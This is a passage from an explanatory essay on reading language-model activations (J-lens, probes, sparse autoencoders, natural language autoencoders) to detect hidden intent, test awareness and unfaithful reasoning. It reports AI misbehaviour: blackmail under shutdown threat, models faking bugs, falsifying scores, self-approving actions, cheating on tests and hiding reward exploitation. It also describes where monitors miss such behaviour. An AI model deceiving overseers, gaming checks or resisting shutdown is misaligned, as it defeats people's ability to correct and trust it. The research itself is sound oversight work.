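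Much the same is true of grammar. When the model predicted the next word of a passage, it correctly chose the adjective "unacceptable", but no word like "adjective" appeared in the lens. Such words did appear when the researchers asked the model what part of speech would come next. They found the same difference for verb tense and for British versus American spelling.

A further experiment distinguished the name of a property from the model's recognition of it. When the researchers told the model to imagine that a piece of JavaScript was written in Python, the word "python" became much more prominent in the lens, but a separate detector for Python code, built to ignore the J-space, hardly moved. Across four kinds of property, real examples moved such detectors by three to six standard deviations, while the instruction to imagine moved them by about one at most. Conversely, a sentence in the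 past tense strongly activated the tense detector but left "past" far down the lens's list. A readout can therefore include a property the model was only told to imagine and omit one it has recognised.

### Large in activity, small in influence

Experiments on two-step questions measure how much verbalizable representations influence an answer and how much other representations do. To complete the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to work out "spider" without writing it. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "spider" with "ant" in the model's internal representations, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts, the swap produced the answer matching the new concept in 70% of trials on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

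Swapping the animal took effect earlier in the network than swapping the number, so the similarity between the directions for "ant" and "6" probably isn't the only reason the animal swap worked.

Planning can also depend on the J-space. Given a first line ending in "night", the model completed a couplet with "the coming fight". Replacing "fight" with "light" in the J-space made it write "the morning light" instead, so the planned rhyme had also influenced the word before it.

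These swaps show that J-lens directions matter, but not whether they matter more than the rest of the activation. The 90-question experiment described earlier tested this. Swapping the J-space part of a middle step's vector changed the answer in 61% of trials, about as often as swapping the J-lens vectors themselves (60%). Swapping the remainder changed it in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers kept the concept from re-entering the J-space.

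The fall from 28% to 6% means that nearly four-fifths of the remainder's effect went through the J-space. Later layers evidently converted the remainder into a verbalizable form before using it. This is encouraging for monitoring, because information that starts outside the J-space may still become readable a few layers later.

The experiment also shows that a component's share of the activity can differ widely from its share of the causal influence. The remainder held more than 85% of the variance, but its direct influence on the answer was about a tenth of the J-space part's. The experiment measured influence only on the answer that depended on the middle step, so the remainder may well have other functions, such as keeping the sentence grammatical, that this test could not detect.

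### Fourteen tasks with the J-space suppressed

Gurnee and colleagues also suppressed the J-space as a whole. They ablated the ten most active J-lens vectors at every token position, sparing words among the model's ten most likely next tokens so that it could still produce its next word. The lightest, medium and heaviest versions covered different layers. As a check, they tested the model on the two-step questions, and accuracy fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero under the heaviest version.

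They then ran fourteen tasks:

| Effect of suppression | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Little or none, even at the heaviest setting | Multiple-choice knowledge questions, finding the odd one out, extracting an answer from a passage, judging sentiment, judging whether a sentence is grammatical |
| Scores fell well below those of the unmodified Haiku 4.5 | Decoding a simple cipher, completing analogies, summarising, open trivia questions, two-step questions, translation, writing sonnets |
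| Much smaller when the model wrote out its reasoning | School mathematics problems, which the model answered once directly and once with a chain of thought |

The mathematics result is consistent with the chain of thought serving as working memory. Once the model has written down an intermediate result, later passes can read it from the text, so losing it from the J-space does less damage.

The J-space and the chain of thought can thus partly substitute for each other. This is a good reason to monitor both, since an intermediate result missing from one may be in the other.

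On ordinary text, suppression changed the model's next-word prediction at relatively few positions. The predictions it disrupted tended to depend on something the model had inferred about the context without stating it, such as the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. The model still wrote fluently, but its predictions became more generic.

The fourteen tasks may not divide exactly as the researchers think. In all five tasks where performance held up under suppression, the model could choose from given options or copy from the text, while most of the tasks where performance collapsed required it to produce its own words. The researchers spared only the most likely *next* tokens, so suppression could have removed words that a translation or a sonnet needed a little later. Damage to word production might explain part of the pattern, but it doesn't explain the two-step questions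 well, because their answer is usually the very next word.

### How Claude adds, and how it says it adds

A well-known case of a model misdescribing its own computation involves simple addition. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model uses parallel paths, one that estimates the sum to be in the nineties and another that works out from the 6 and the 9 that the last digit is 5. Together, these results give 95.

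When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. Dehaene and Naccache compare this to choice blindness, in which people confidently explain choices they didn't make.

The J-lens also helps show how the two paths meet. Gurnee and colleagues applied it to learned features, which are small components that researchers extract from part of a network. One feature, which responds to sums ending in 95, combines a rough estimate with an exact last digit. The lens showed it taking in numbers that end in 5 and numbers whose last two digits are close to 95, then promoting 95 and suppressing competing answers.

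*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) proposes a different account, in which models represent numbers along a helix and add them with an algorithm called "Clock". On a dial with ten marks, starting at 6 and moving forward 9 marks leads to 5, the last digit of 15. Because 5 and 95 fall on the same mark, the model also needs information about size. This account fits reasonably well with the two paths, and it is just as different from carrying the 1.

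The model probably learned to add by predicting the answers to sums, and learned to describe addition from people's explanations, so its description may not match its method. The description can be false without any intent to deceive, which makes it harder to catch because the model has no hidden, accurate account that a readout could find.

Longer calculations mix the two kinds of processing. For "(4+17)*2+7", the lens shows 21, 42 and 49 in turn, as described earlier. Gurnee and colleagues tested each step in Claude Sonnet 4.5:

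- Swapping 4 or 17 for another number had essentially no effect on the answer, so the first addition seems to happen outside the J-space.
- Swapping 21 for 63 made the model much more likely to answer 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7.
- Swapping "doubled" for "tripled" changed the answer to 70, which is 21 × 3 + 7.

The model can apparently put the result of the first addition into words, but not the process that produced it. When the researchers mapped what influenced the final answer, most of the influence came from parts of the activations that the lens couldn't translate into words. This is consistent with the results on the two-step questions, because those tested only which part of an activation identifies one intermediate result, while the map covers everything needed to calculate the answer.

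For safety monitoring, the hidden process often matters less than its results. Someone checking an agent that moves money needs to know which account it chose and why, but usually doesn't need to know how it added up the balance. But asking the agent to explain its method is risky, because it may describe a plausible method that it didn't use.

### Facts stored where questions don't reach

Models can also store the same fact in two forms, only one of which they can report. Gurnee and colleagues point to work by Paul Bogdan and Jack Lindsey on how models keep track of the people and things in a text. Suppose a story describes a tall man and then a short woman. While the model reads about the woman, it stores her height in a "slot" of its activations for whatever the text is describing now, and the man's height in a second slot for whatever it described before. The model can use only the first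 slot to answer explicit questions.

The model uses the second slot when working out how the two people relate to each other. Presumably it can still report the man's height by looking back at the words that described him, where he was in the first slot, so it is only the copy in the second slot that it can't report. If that copy affects what the model does, questioning the model about it may not reveal the influence. A detector trained on the first slot would probably miss it too, because the two slots use largely separate directions.

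### Is flexible reasoning verbalizable, and routine processing not?

To explain these results, Gurnee and colleagues propose that the model uses the J-space when it has to pass an intermediate result to whichever circuit the context requires, and bypasses it when the computation is automatic.

Nanda suggests why training might produce this. Many circuits depend on whether a text is about France, including those that look up the country's capital, language and currency. It is efficient for all of them to use the same direction for "France", much as programmers agree on a standard format for data that many programs share. If only one circuit produces a piece of information and only one other reads it, a format that only those two use works just as well. The character count in the line-break task looks like an example.

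An experiment on shared concepts gives the rule mixed support. The researchers swapped one country for another in prompts that asked four different things about it, and the answer changed to match in 42 of 48 trials. The same procedure failed in all 48 trials with number words, even though asking different things about a number seems just as flexible as asking them about a country. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or the J-lens vectors for number words may poorly match the directions it uses. The successful swaps in the arithmetic problem show that numbers can sometimes pass through the J-space.

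Better support comes from an experiment in which the model did two silent tasks while copying a sentence. When it had to concentrate on two concepts, such as citrus fruits and farm animals, both appeared at the same token about as often as chance would predict. When it had to think about fruit and solve an arithmetic problem, the two shared a token much less often than chance would predict (9% against 29%). The computed answer also appeared in only 72% of trials, compared with 95% when arithmetic was the only task. Multi-step calculation seems to need a limited resource that keeping a concept in mind doesn't.

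The fourteen tasks fit the rule less well. Finding the odd one out seems flexible, since the model must work out on the spot what the other items have in common, yet it survived suppression. Trivia questions mostly need a single fact, and the researchers list one-step recall among the automatic tasks. But performance collapsed on open trivia and not on multiple-choice knowledge questions. It also collapsed on translation, which should be routine for a model trained on so much multilingual text.

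The researchers say they cannot predict whether an arbitrary computation will use the J-space. They also suggest that one could define a model's automatic tasks as those that don't need it. The rule that automatic tasks don't need the J-space would then be true by definition, but it wouldn't help someone decide whether to rely on a readout for a new kind of task. Falsifying a test result or hiding a mistake might or might not need the J-space.

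### Could a harmful habit become automatic?

Gurnee and colleagues warn, based on tasks like line-breaking, that well-practised misbehaviour might also bypass verbalizable representations. Models have seen enormous amounts of text with regular line breaks, and they developed machinery for it that works without the J-space. Reinforcement learning also repeats similar situations many times and strengthens whatever earns a reward. For example, a coding agent might be rewarded repeatedly for making a failing test pass by special-casing the expected answer. At first it might have to recognise that the test is beatable, consider cheating and choose to do it. After enough repetition, a failing test might trigger the edit directly. The agent would then no longer need concepts like "cheat", and a readout might show nothing suspicious.

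The argument applies best to harmful acts that recur in nearly the same form. To sabotage an unfamiliar project, a model would have to combine facts it had never seen together, and performance on that kind of task collapsed without the J-space. A complicated one-off plan is therefore less likely to be processed automatically than a simple trick repeated across thousands of tasks. Repeated tricks are also easier to recognise from the agent's actions, once someone knows what to look for. The more worrying cases are habits that look innocent each time, such as leaving a failed check out of a report.

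Gurnee and colleagues present this as a possibility and didn't test it directly. Their experiments establish its first premise, that models can carry out useful, learned behaviour without the relevant verbalizable representations, but not that reinforcement learning moves a behaviour from processing that uses those representations to processing that doesn't.

One of their results is evidence against the idea that practice quickly makes cheating automatic. They examined a model that other researchers had trained first on documents about cheating at coding tasks and then by reinforcement learning in coding environments, where it learned to cheat often. On ordinary coding requests, words such as "fake" and "secretly" appeared in the lens at the start of the model's replies. These words were already present after the training on documents, and reinforcement learning made them more prominent.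 If cheating had quickly become automatic, they should have begun to fade.

This is only modest evidence against the argument. The documents described the cheating in words, so the model may have learned those concepts from them before any practice began. A model that discovered how to cheat on its own might never form them. The training may also have been too short to produce a habit. As the Spanish passages showed, a word can be prominent in the lens without causing the behaviour.

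A second experiment did test causes, but for good behaviour instead of bad. The researchers trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections when interrupted during a task, then tested it without interruptions. On a test of whether it would admit that a reported software bug was invented, its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the J-lens directions for 176 words related to ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22, so most of the improvement depended on those directions.

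On a second test, in which the model had secret instructions to mislead users, training lowered the deception score from 0.38 to 0.05. Removing 63 such directions raised the trained model's score to 0.23, but it also raised the untrained model's to 0.48. The trained model now scored 0.25 lower than the untrained model, compared with 0.33 lower before the removal, so about three-quarters of the benefit remained. That remaining benefit may have depended on words missing from the researchers' list, or on changes that the lens can't detect.

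So training can change behaviour through verbalizable representations, but the second test doesn't rule out other routes. The method also made changes through verbalizable representations more likely, because it trained the model on words. Reinforcement learning usually rewards actions regardless of how the model produces them.

A direct test would track one harmful trick through a long run of reinforcement learning. At regular intervals, researchers would measure how often the model used the trick, how strongly related words appeared in the lens, and how much ablating those words reduced the trick's use. If the habit argument is right, ablation should gradually lose its effect while the trick remains common. The words might disappear later or not at all, so a monitor that only checked for them could still seem reliable after they had stopped influencing the model's use of the trick.

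## Reading harmful intent from a model's activations

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes six cases from safety audits in which Anthropic's researchers used the J-lens to examine Claude models that misbehaved or had a strong incentive to. In each case, the lens showed words for something the model's output did not reveal. A monitor's designers need to know how often a readout would do this across all harmful episodes (the *s* in the miss-rate formula) and how often it would show the same words when nothing was wrong. Neither rate can be estimated from these six cases, and the studies that come closer to measuring them are less encouraging.

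### The blackmail scenario

The researchers looked most closely at the staged scenario described earlier, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down. As the model read the emails about the affair, the lens showed "leverage", "compromise" and "scandal". When it read about the shutdown, the lens showed "threat", "survival" and "preservation". Just before the model began its reply, the lens's output included "threatening", "murder" and "solution".

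The unaltered model never attempted blackmail, even though these words look like a plan for it. A model's activations over a prompt don't depend on what it writes afterwards, so the lens showed the same words at the start of every run from the same prompt. An alarm based on them would have been false every time. The words may show only that the model recognised an opportunity for blackmail, which it also has to do to refuse.

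The lens also showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt. Gurnee and colleagues chose 28 such words that clearly referred to an artificial scene and ranked in the lens's top 20 somewhere in the six versions of the prompt. Removing the directions for these words raised blackmail attempts from 0 to 13 of 180 and cut the share of runs in which the model stated that the scenario was a test from 71% to 3%.

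Nanda objects that part of this may come from steering the model's output words. Removing the direction for "fake" makes the model less likely to write "fake", and once a model has written that a scene is a test, that sentence influences what it writes next. Deleting the same words from its output vocabulary might also have substantially reduced how often it said the scene was a test. He still expects some real effect, because the unaltered model never attempted blackmail, even when it didn't mention a test.

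The published figures give his last point some support. In 29% of the unaltered runs, or about 52, the model did not say that the scene was a test. At the altered runs' 7% rate of blackmail, about four of those 52 should have contained it, but none did. The chance of that would be roughly 2% if the runs were independent, which they may not be, since they came from only six prompts. So recognizing the test probably restrained the model even when it didn't write that recognition down. Banning the 28 words from the output while leaving the activations alone would separate the two effects more cleanly.

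### Cases from audits of Claude Opus

In one test, an auditing agent invited Claude Opus 4.5 to look up whatever interested it, then returned fake search results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model ignored the results and described made-up progress in interpretability instead. The lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud" over the false results, which suggests that the model had taken them for a prompt injection. Nanda writes that he would not have thought of this explanation on a first reading, and he considers the case strong support for using the lens to generate hypotheses.

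The other four cases come from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, and one of them is the falsified score file described earlier. In another, the model failed to find a bug in a codebase, so it inserted one and prepared to present it as a bug it had found. The lens showed "panic" at the comma where the model changed course and "fake" at the word "add", before anything in its text suggested deception. In a third, the model had a subagent approve its own action and then treated the approval as if a person had given it. The lens showed "fake" and "fraud" as the model wrote the message, and "unsafe" as it acted.

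The remaining case is harder to interpret. A tool returned a wrong value, and the model reported the correct one without mentioning the change. The lens showed "secret" right after the wrong value, but it had already shown "hiding" before the tool returned anything. Gurnee and colleagues attribute "hiding" to the system prompt, which described tool calls as private. A monitor searching for signs of concealment would therefore have flagged the model even if the tool had worked and the model had reported its result faithfully.

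Nanda regards the Opus 4.6 cases as only circumstantial evidence that the lens could help to detect hidden deception.

### Two models trained to misbehave

Model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a known flaw, make a fairer test because they can be compared with a clean version. One example is the coding model from the previous section, which learned to cheat on programming tasks. Gurnee and colleagues compared four versions of it: a baseline without the special training, and the model after training on documents about cheating, after reinforcement learning on coding tasks, and after further safety training. They gave each version 40 ordinary coding prompts, half of which included a test to pass, and counted how often words such as "fake", "trick" and "secretly" reached the lens's top ten at the start of the reply.

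The baseline showed almost none of these words, while the other three versions showed many on both kinds of prompt. Safety training only partly reduced them. When a user asked for a function to validate credit-card numbers, with no test to cheat on, the lens showed many words like "fraud" and "deliberately". It showed no such signal in any version on prompts unrelated to coding.

The signal was strongest when the researchers forced the reply to begin with "I". It was weaker over the first 20 tokens of replies that the model wrote freely, which is the kind of text a monitor of real traffic would have to read. Because the words appeared on requests that gave the model nothing to cheat on, they reveal a tendency of the model rather than a particular act. That could help a developer decide whether to release a model, but it is much less useful for finding the replies that contain cheating. Nanda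 isn't particularly impressed by this result because he suspects that broad misalignment of this kind leaves a strong, easily detected direction in the activations.

The second model organism appeases reward models, the models that score answers during training. Samuel Marks and colleagues had trained it on documents about a fictional study that found certain biases in all reward models, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit those biases and hide that it was doing so. In the later experiment, "reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 words at the start of the model's replies, even when the user only asked for 17 times 23. Neither word appeared in a baseline model on any prompt, and the logit lens did not find either word in the trained model.

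This result impressed Nanda much more, because uncovering the hidden objective had originally taken many researchers a lot of work. But he points out that narrow training tends to make a model represent the training topic all the time. A flaw that arose as a small by-product of ordinary training might leave a much fainter trace.

### From chosen examples to error rates

In the Opus cases, researchers read the lens by hand and could see from the transcript what the model had done, which makes it easy to find a fitting word. Taking 25 words per token at each of ten layers gives 1.25 million words for a 5,000-token transcript, and "fake" or "secret" is likely to be among them. To know how much such a word means, researchers would have to count how often it appears at comparable moments in transcripts where the model behaved well. Baselines provide a small-scale comparison of this kind for the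 two model organisms but not for the Opus cases.

They also provide no evidence about harmful plans that the lens misses. Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that every harmful plan would appear in the lens, since its vocabulary is limited and practised misbehaviour may bypass it. Comparing the lens with other readouts gives better evidence on misses, because they fail in different ways.

### Probes and sparse features

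A linear probe takes in an activation and gives out one number. Researchers collect activations from examples they have labelled, such as honest and deceptive replies, and fit a weight for each coordinate so that the weighted sum separates the two groups:

score = w · h + b

Here *h* is the activation, *w* is the list of weights and *b* is a constant. Running a probe takes very little computation, so a developer can apply one to every token. But each probe covers only the concept someone labelled, and it learns whatever distinguishes examples of that concept from the others. If most of the deceptive replies in the training set are long, the probe may partly detect length.

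A sparse autoencoder doesn't need labels. It learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rebuilds each activation from a few of them:

h = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + e

The *d*s are directions from the dictionary, the *a*s are their strengths, and *e* is the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. Nearly all the strengths are zero, so each activation yields a short list of active features. A person or another model then has to work out what each feature represents, usually by reading the texts that activate it most.

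The remainder *e* is the first thing this method misses. If the features account for 80% of the variance in a model's activations, the other 20% has no features, so nobody can search it by name. A small remainder can still matter, for the same reason that a small activity share can have a large causal share. A sparse autoencoder can also lack a feature for a concept that was rare in its training text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained a sparse autoencoder on general text and applied it to a version of the reward-appeasing model. The autoencoder had features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that these were biases of reward models. In earlier work, auditors had succeeded with sparse autoencoders only when the training text included the documents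 that had created the flaw, and developers will rarely be able to identify those documents in advance.

### Models that describe activations

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer, in ordinary language, questions about another model's activations. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes a recent version that receives activations from every layer of the monitored model, for up to 2,048 tokens of a transcript. Three-quarters of its training consisted of modelling the user and predicting the surrounding text, and only 5% of predicting the next step in a chain of thought. Such an oracle's answers about hidden intentions depend heavily on its ability to generalise from other tasks.

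An oracle's answers also depend on how the question is worded. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained several oracles and found that simple rewordings shifted their scores by about 10% in either direction. The oracles also gave confident but made-up answers. In a test about bypassing electronic locks, one explained the model's behaviour with an irrelevant theory about memorable brand names. An oracle may also answer yes to a question such as "Does the model think its user is Russian?" because the question itself makes that answer plausible.

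Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) avoid this problem by working without a question. An NLA consists of two modified copies of the monitored model. The verbalizer turns one activation into a few short paragraphs, and the reconstructor tries to recover the activation from that text alone. According to Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, the pair's score depends on how similar the recovered activation is to the original, so reinforcement learning favours descriptions that help the reconstructor recover it accurately.

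Nothing in that objective requires the text to make sense to people. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude, since some early runs without this step ended in garbled text. They measured success as

share explained = 1 − (average squared error ÷ variance of the activations)

This was about 0.3–0.4 after the initial training and 0.6–0.8 at the end.

These figures are higher than the J-space's 10%, but they don't establish that most of a model's activity can be put into words. The reconstructor has learned which properties of activations tend to occur together, so it can use a description such as "a rhyming couplet about a rabbit" to fill in a good deal about grammar and layout that the description leaves out. Still, the result shows that the size of the unread part depends greatly on the readout, and that content outside the J-space may still be describable.

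NLAs have also produced useful findings. In a training transcript, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro despite instructions not to, and defined a variable called "No_macro_used", which it set to true. The NLA descriptions referred to misleading a grader, which the model's output never mentioned. In another test, Claude Opus 4.6 received the answer 492 from a rigged calculator but reported the correct answer, 491, much as in the silent substitution described above. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then looked back at that result. A separate method that traces influence through the network supported this. References to deception appeared only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive. Someone who had seen only "hiding" and "secret" in the J-lens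 might well have concluded that the model had planned to deceive.

The descriptions contain many false details, and often quote sentences that aren't in the text or name people it doesn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were right more often than specifics, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at neighbouring tokens. But they could check only claims about the text, because nobody can look up whether a claim about the model's intentions is true.

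An NLA can also miss relevant information. In the audit of the reward-appeasing model, an NLA trained on a layer just before the middle of the network revealed the central idea of reward-model bias, but one trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through did not. Descriptions can run to 500 tokens each, so covering every token at one layer of a 10,000-token transcript could take five million tokens. The researchers therefore sampled 50 tokens from each reply, and in the blackmail scenario this detected less awareness of being tested than the model had openly stated. Even tokens right next to the open statement had descriptions that didn't mention this awareness.

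### Do the descriptions only restate the input?

When a language model describes another model's activation, it could be reporting what that model computed, or it could be recovering the original text from the activation and commenting on that, as any reader of the text could. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?* that earlier tests could not distinguish between the two. They use the term "privileged information" for information available only by looking inside the model. If a description contains none, reading it gives a monitor no advantage over reading the transcript.

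The first tests used questions that earlier researchers had used to validate such methods, such as what currency is used in a country mentioned in the text. A trained verbalizer with access to a Llama model's activations answered 64% correctly on average. The same kind of model did equally well when given only the text. With a Ministral model, the text alone gave better results, 68% compared with 61% with access to activations.

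Next, they trained a model to reconstruct the input from the activations and had another model answer the questions from the reconstructed text. When the first model could use the activations of all tokens at one layer, the answers were about as accurate as the verbalizer's on most tasks. The activations therefore contained enough of the input to explain the verbalizer's success, though this doesn't prove that the verbalizer worked by recovering the input.

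In their last experiment, they removed the shortcut by training the monitored model on biographies of invented people, so that the answers were in that model's weights and nowhere in the prompt. Two verbalization methods got none of the questions right, and training the verbalizer on other material from the same fictional world made no difference. A linear probe on the same activations was right 25% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing, so the activations contained some information about the answers that the text descriptions failed to convey.

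The verbalizer was evidently guessing from the people's names. It seemed to do much better when they had realistic names and attributes typical of their backgrounds, naming the right country 72% of the time, but most scores fell close to zero once the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people.

*Activation Oracles* (2025) replies with newer, more broadly trained models. On yes-or-no questions about Li's invented people, the oracles for some Llama and Qwen models did better than the models that had learned the biographies. An oracle that has never seen the biographies can get such answers only from the activations, so text descriptions can sometimes convey privileged information. This evidence is limited because yes-or-no questions are easier than naming an attribute and already contain the right option.

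For NLAs, the answer is mixed. Their descriptions sometimes quote the input but can't reproduce all of it, since many of the training texts were longer than the 500-token limit. However, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that a model with access to the full text would probably do well on all five of their main evaluations, which is the same objection Li and colleagues raised.

The best evidence comes from a case where the user's message gave little reason to expect the model's behavior. An early version of Opus 4.6 answered a despairing message in English with a reply in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian before the message reached "vodka", its first stereotypically Russian word. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", and they later found faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated replies.

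The audit of the reward-appeasing model is less convincing on this point. NLA descriptions helped an auditing agent discover the hidden objective without access to the training data, which sparse features did not reliably do. But the verbalizer started as a copy of the flawed model, so it had already learned about reward-model biases. Its descriptions of them may have come from its own weights instead of the activation. This may not matter to an auditor who wants to know whether a model has a hidden objective, because the copy has the same knowledge as the model, but it is crucial for a monitor that has to determine whether the objective was active in a particular episode.

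This objection applies less to the J-lens, because it is a fixed matrix that adds no knowledge of its own. It can still display words that only reflect the topic of the input. The obvious control for any readout is to give a capable model only the transcript and count how many of the same cases it identifies.

### Where the J-lens fell behind

The appendix to Anthropic's J-lens paper tests whether an automated auditor could use the lens without a researcher choosing where to look. An agent received six transcripts and 18 claims about what the model had represented in them. It could query a readout at any token, and a judge scored its conclusions and evidence out of ten. With the J-lens, the agent did about as well as with an NLA on four transcripts and clearly worse on the other two.

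One was the Russian reply, where the agent scored 6.0 with the lens and 9.9 with the NLA. The lens showed no specifically Russian words before "vodka", so the agent wrongly concluded that the model had not yet formed the idea. In the other, the system prompt said that even numbers earned a reward, the user asked for an odd number, and the model answered 42. The agent scored 4.5 with the lens and 10.0 with the NLA. One claim concerned whether the model registered that its answer had achieved a hidden goal and whether it suspected it was being evaluated. The lens showed "reward", "contestant" and "rejection", which the agent found suggestive but inconclusive. Nanda suggests that "reward" is too ambiguous by itself.

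The comparison favours the NLA because the correct answers came from an earlier study that used NLAs, and because the lens was limited to a single layer. But the NLA's findings have some independent support. The faulty training data supports the one about Russian. In the reward case, the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description, converted the change back into an activation and added it to the model, which then gave odd numbers much more often. This supports the claim that the model represented the reward, but not the claim that it suspected an evaluation.

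### Detecting awareness of a test

Most of the available detection figures concern whether a model recognises that it is being tested, not whether it intends harm. A model that recognises tests can behave well only during them, and its written reasoning is a poor guide to whether it has recognised one. According to the Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic's safety report on that model, AISI found that Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of evaluations when asked afterwards, compared with 12.5% for its predecessor. But it mentioned being tested without being asked in only 2.3% of evaluations, down from 11.0%.

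NLA descriptions of Opus 4.6 pointed to such awareness in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those 10, the model never mentioned it in writing. The method also flagged 2 of 50 transcripts of real coding work, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations.

Gurnee and colleagues built a simple J-lens score from the words "fictional" and "simulation" and compared it with the NLA's verdicts. The score reached an AUC of 0.853. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

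That is less useful than it sounds, because the NLA had flagged only 198 of about 94,000 positions. If the scores of flagged and unflagged positions follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that catches half of the flagged positions (99) would also catch about 7% of the unflagged ones (roughly 6,500). Some of those 6,500 might be cases that the NLA missed, since neither method is a ground truth. A real monitor would face a similar problem with any rare misbehaviour.

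Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, tried to obtain a label that doesn't depend on another readout. They trained the open model Qwen3.5-27B to put the sign § in its answer whenever it believed it was in an evaluation, and to leave that belief out of its written reasoning. How often the sign appeared depended strongly on what they told the model. On one set of harmful requests, it appeared in 5% of answers by default, in 94% when the system prompt said the model was in an evaluation, and in none when the prompt said it wasn't.

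They then tested ten probes, 22 ways of scoring the J-lens and an activation oracle, all built on the original model and therefore blind to the meaning of §. The best version of each, read just before the model began to reason, gave these AUCs:

| Prompts | Linear probe | J-lens | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real user conversations | 0.794 | 0.821 | 0.562 |
| Reasoning benchmark | 0.850 | 0.777 | 0.716 |
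| Benchmark designed to test evaluation awareness | 0.512 | 0.657 | 0.702 |
| Prompts with evaluation triggers | 0.527 | 0.516 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.661 | 0.717 | 0.632 |

Even these figures may be too high, because they come from the best of many versions tried on the same data. Prompts in the reasoning benchmark also begin with "Answer" or "Make", and that first word alone predicts the sign with an AUC of 0.973, so a readout could succeed there by detecting the wording.

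Other features of the test put the readouts at a disadvantage. The sign correlates much more strongly with the format of exam questions than with suspicious requests, so it doesn't capture everything that could be called awareness. The extra training may also have shifted the directions that the readouts rely on. But Donnelly and colleagues consider the setting easy, since their model relies on obvious cues and signals its belief openly in its answers. Their results are a strong reason not to treat a negative result from a current readout as evidence that a model has noticed nothing.

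### Detectable, but is it used?

In Li's experiment, a simple probe found information that two text methods could not convey. This can happen because a word readout uses only certain directions in the activations, while a probe can use any direction that helps it fit its training examples. Suppose an activation has three coordinates, and only the first two affect the model's words when averaged over many texts. The J-lens then gives the same list of words for (1, 2, 0) and (1, 2, 3), but a probe with weights (0, 0, 1) outputs 0 for the first and 3 for the second. The third coordinate might hold something like the length of a line, which the model uses without stating it.

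A probe can also be accurate even if the model doesn't use the information it detects. Later layers may ignore information left over from an earlier step. The probe may have picked up a side effect, such as the word "Answer" at the start of a prompt. Or it may combine many weak hints in a way that no part of the network does. High accuracy doesn't rule out any of these cases, so researchers have to change the activation along the probe's direction and see whether behaviour changes. Davide and Collovà did this with their truth probe and found no effect, but removing a direction was a weak test in that case, as noted earlier.

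Donnelly's study found the opposite. One of its probe directions did no better than chance as a detector, with a median AUC of 0.485. But adding it to the model's activations raised the rate of § on the harmful requests from 5% to 41%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 0.2%. A direction can therefore strongly influence behaviour when researchers add or subtract it, yet be a poor guide to what the model is doing without that intervention.

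A probe can work as a monitor even if it reads information that the model doesn't use, provided that the information reliably accompanies the harmful act. But this correlation may break when the tasks change or the developer trains the model further, and the probe's score wouldn't reveal the break. If the act instead depends on the information, the model can't lose the information and still misbehave in the same way.

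## How often written reasoning omits what drove the answer

Faithfulness is the degree to which a model's written reasoning states what produced its answer. To test it, researchers usually ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to one of the options. If the model switches to the hinted option, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

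The test resembles Nisbett and Wilson's stocking study, in which position affected shoppers' choices but never appeared among their reasons. Miles Turpin and colleagues applied this approach to language models in 2023 in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one experiment, they arranged the worked examples in the prompt so that the right answer was always (A). GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then chose (A) too often on new questions, and biases of this kind lowered their accuracy by as much as 36%. Of 426 explanations that supported a biased answer, only one mentioned the bias. The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* disputes some of the conclusions people have drawn from the study, but accepts that it rules out the simplest picture, in which the question affects the answer only through the written reasoning.

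### Scoring the reasoning

The simplest score, which *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) defines formally, is:

score = changed answers whose reasoning credits the hint ÷ all answers that changed to the hinted option

Some of those answers would have changed anyway, because models often answer the same question differently on a second try. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic corrected for this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Let *n* be the number of options, *p* the share of questions on which the answer changes to the hinted option, and *q* the share on which it changes to some other option. Apart from the original answer and the hinted one, there are *n* − 2 options. If chance changes spread evenly, the hinted option should attract as many of them as each of the others does, which is *q* ÷ (*n* − 2). The share of changes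 that the hint really caused is then:

*α* = 1 − *q* ÷ ((*n* − 2) × *p*)

The corrected score is the simple score divided by *α*, up to a maximum of 1.

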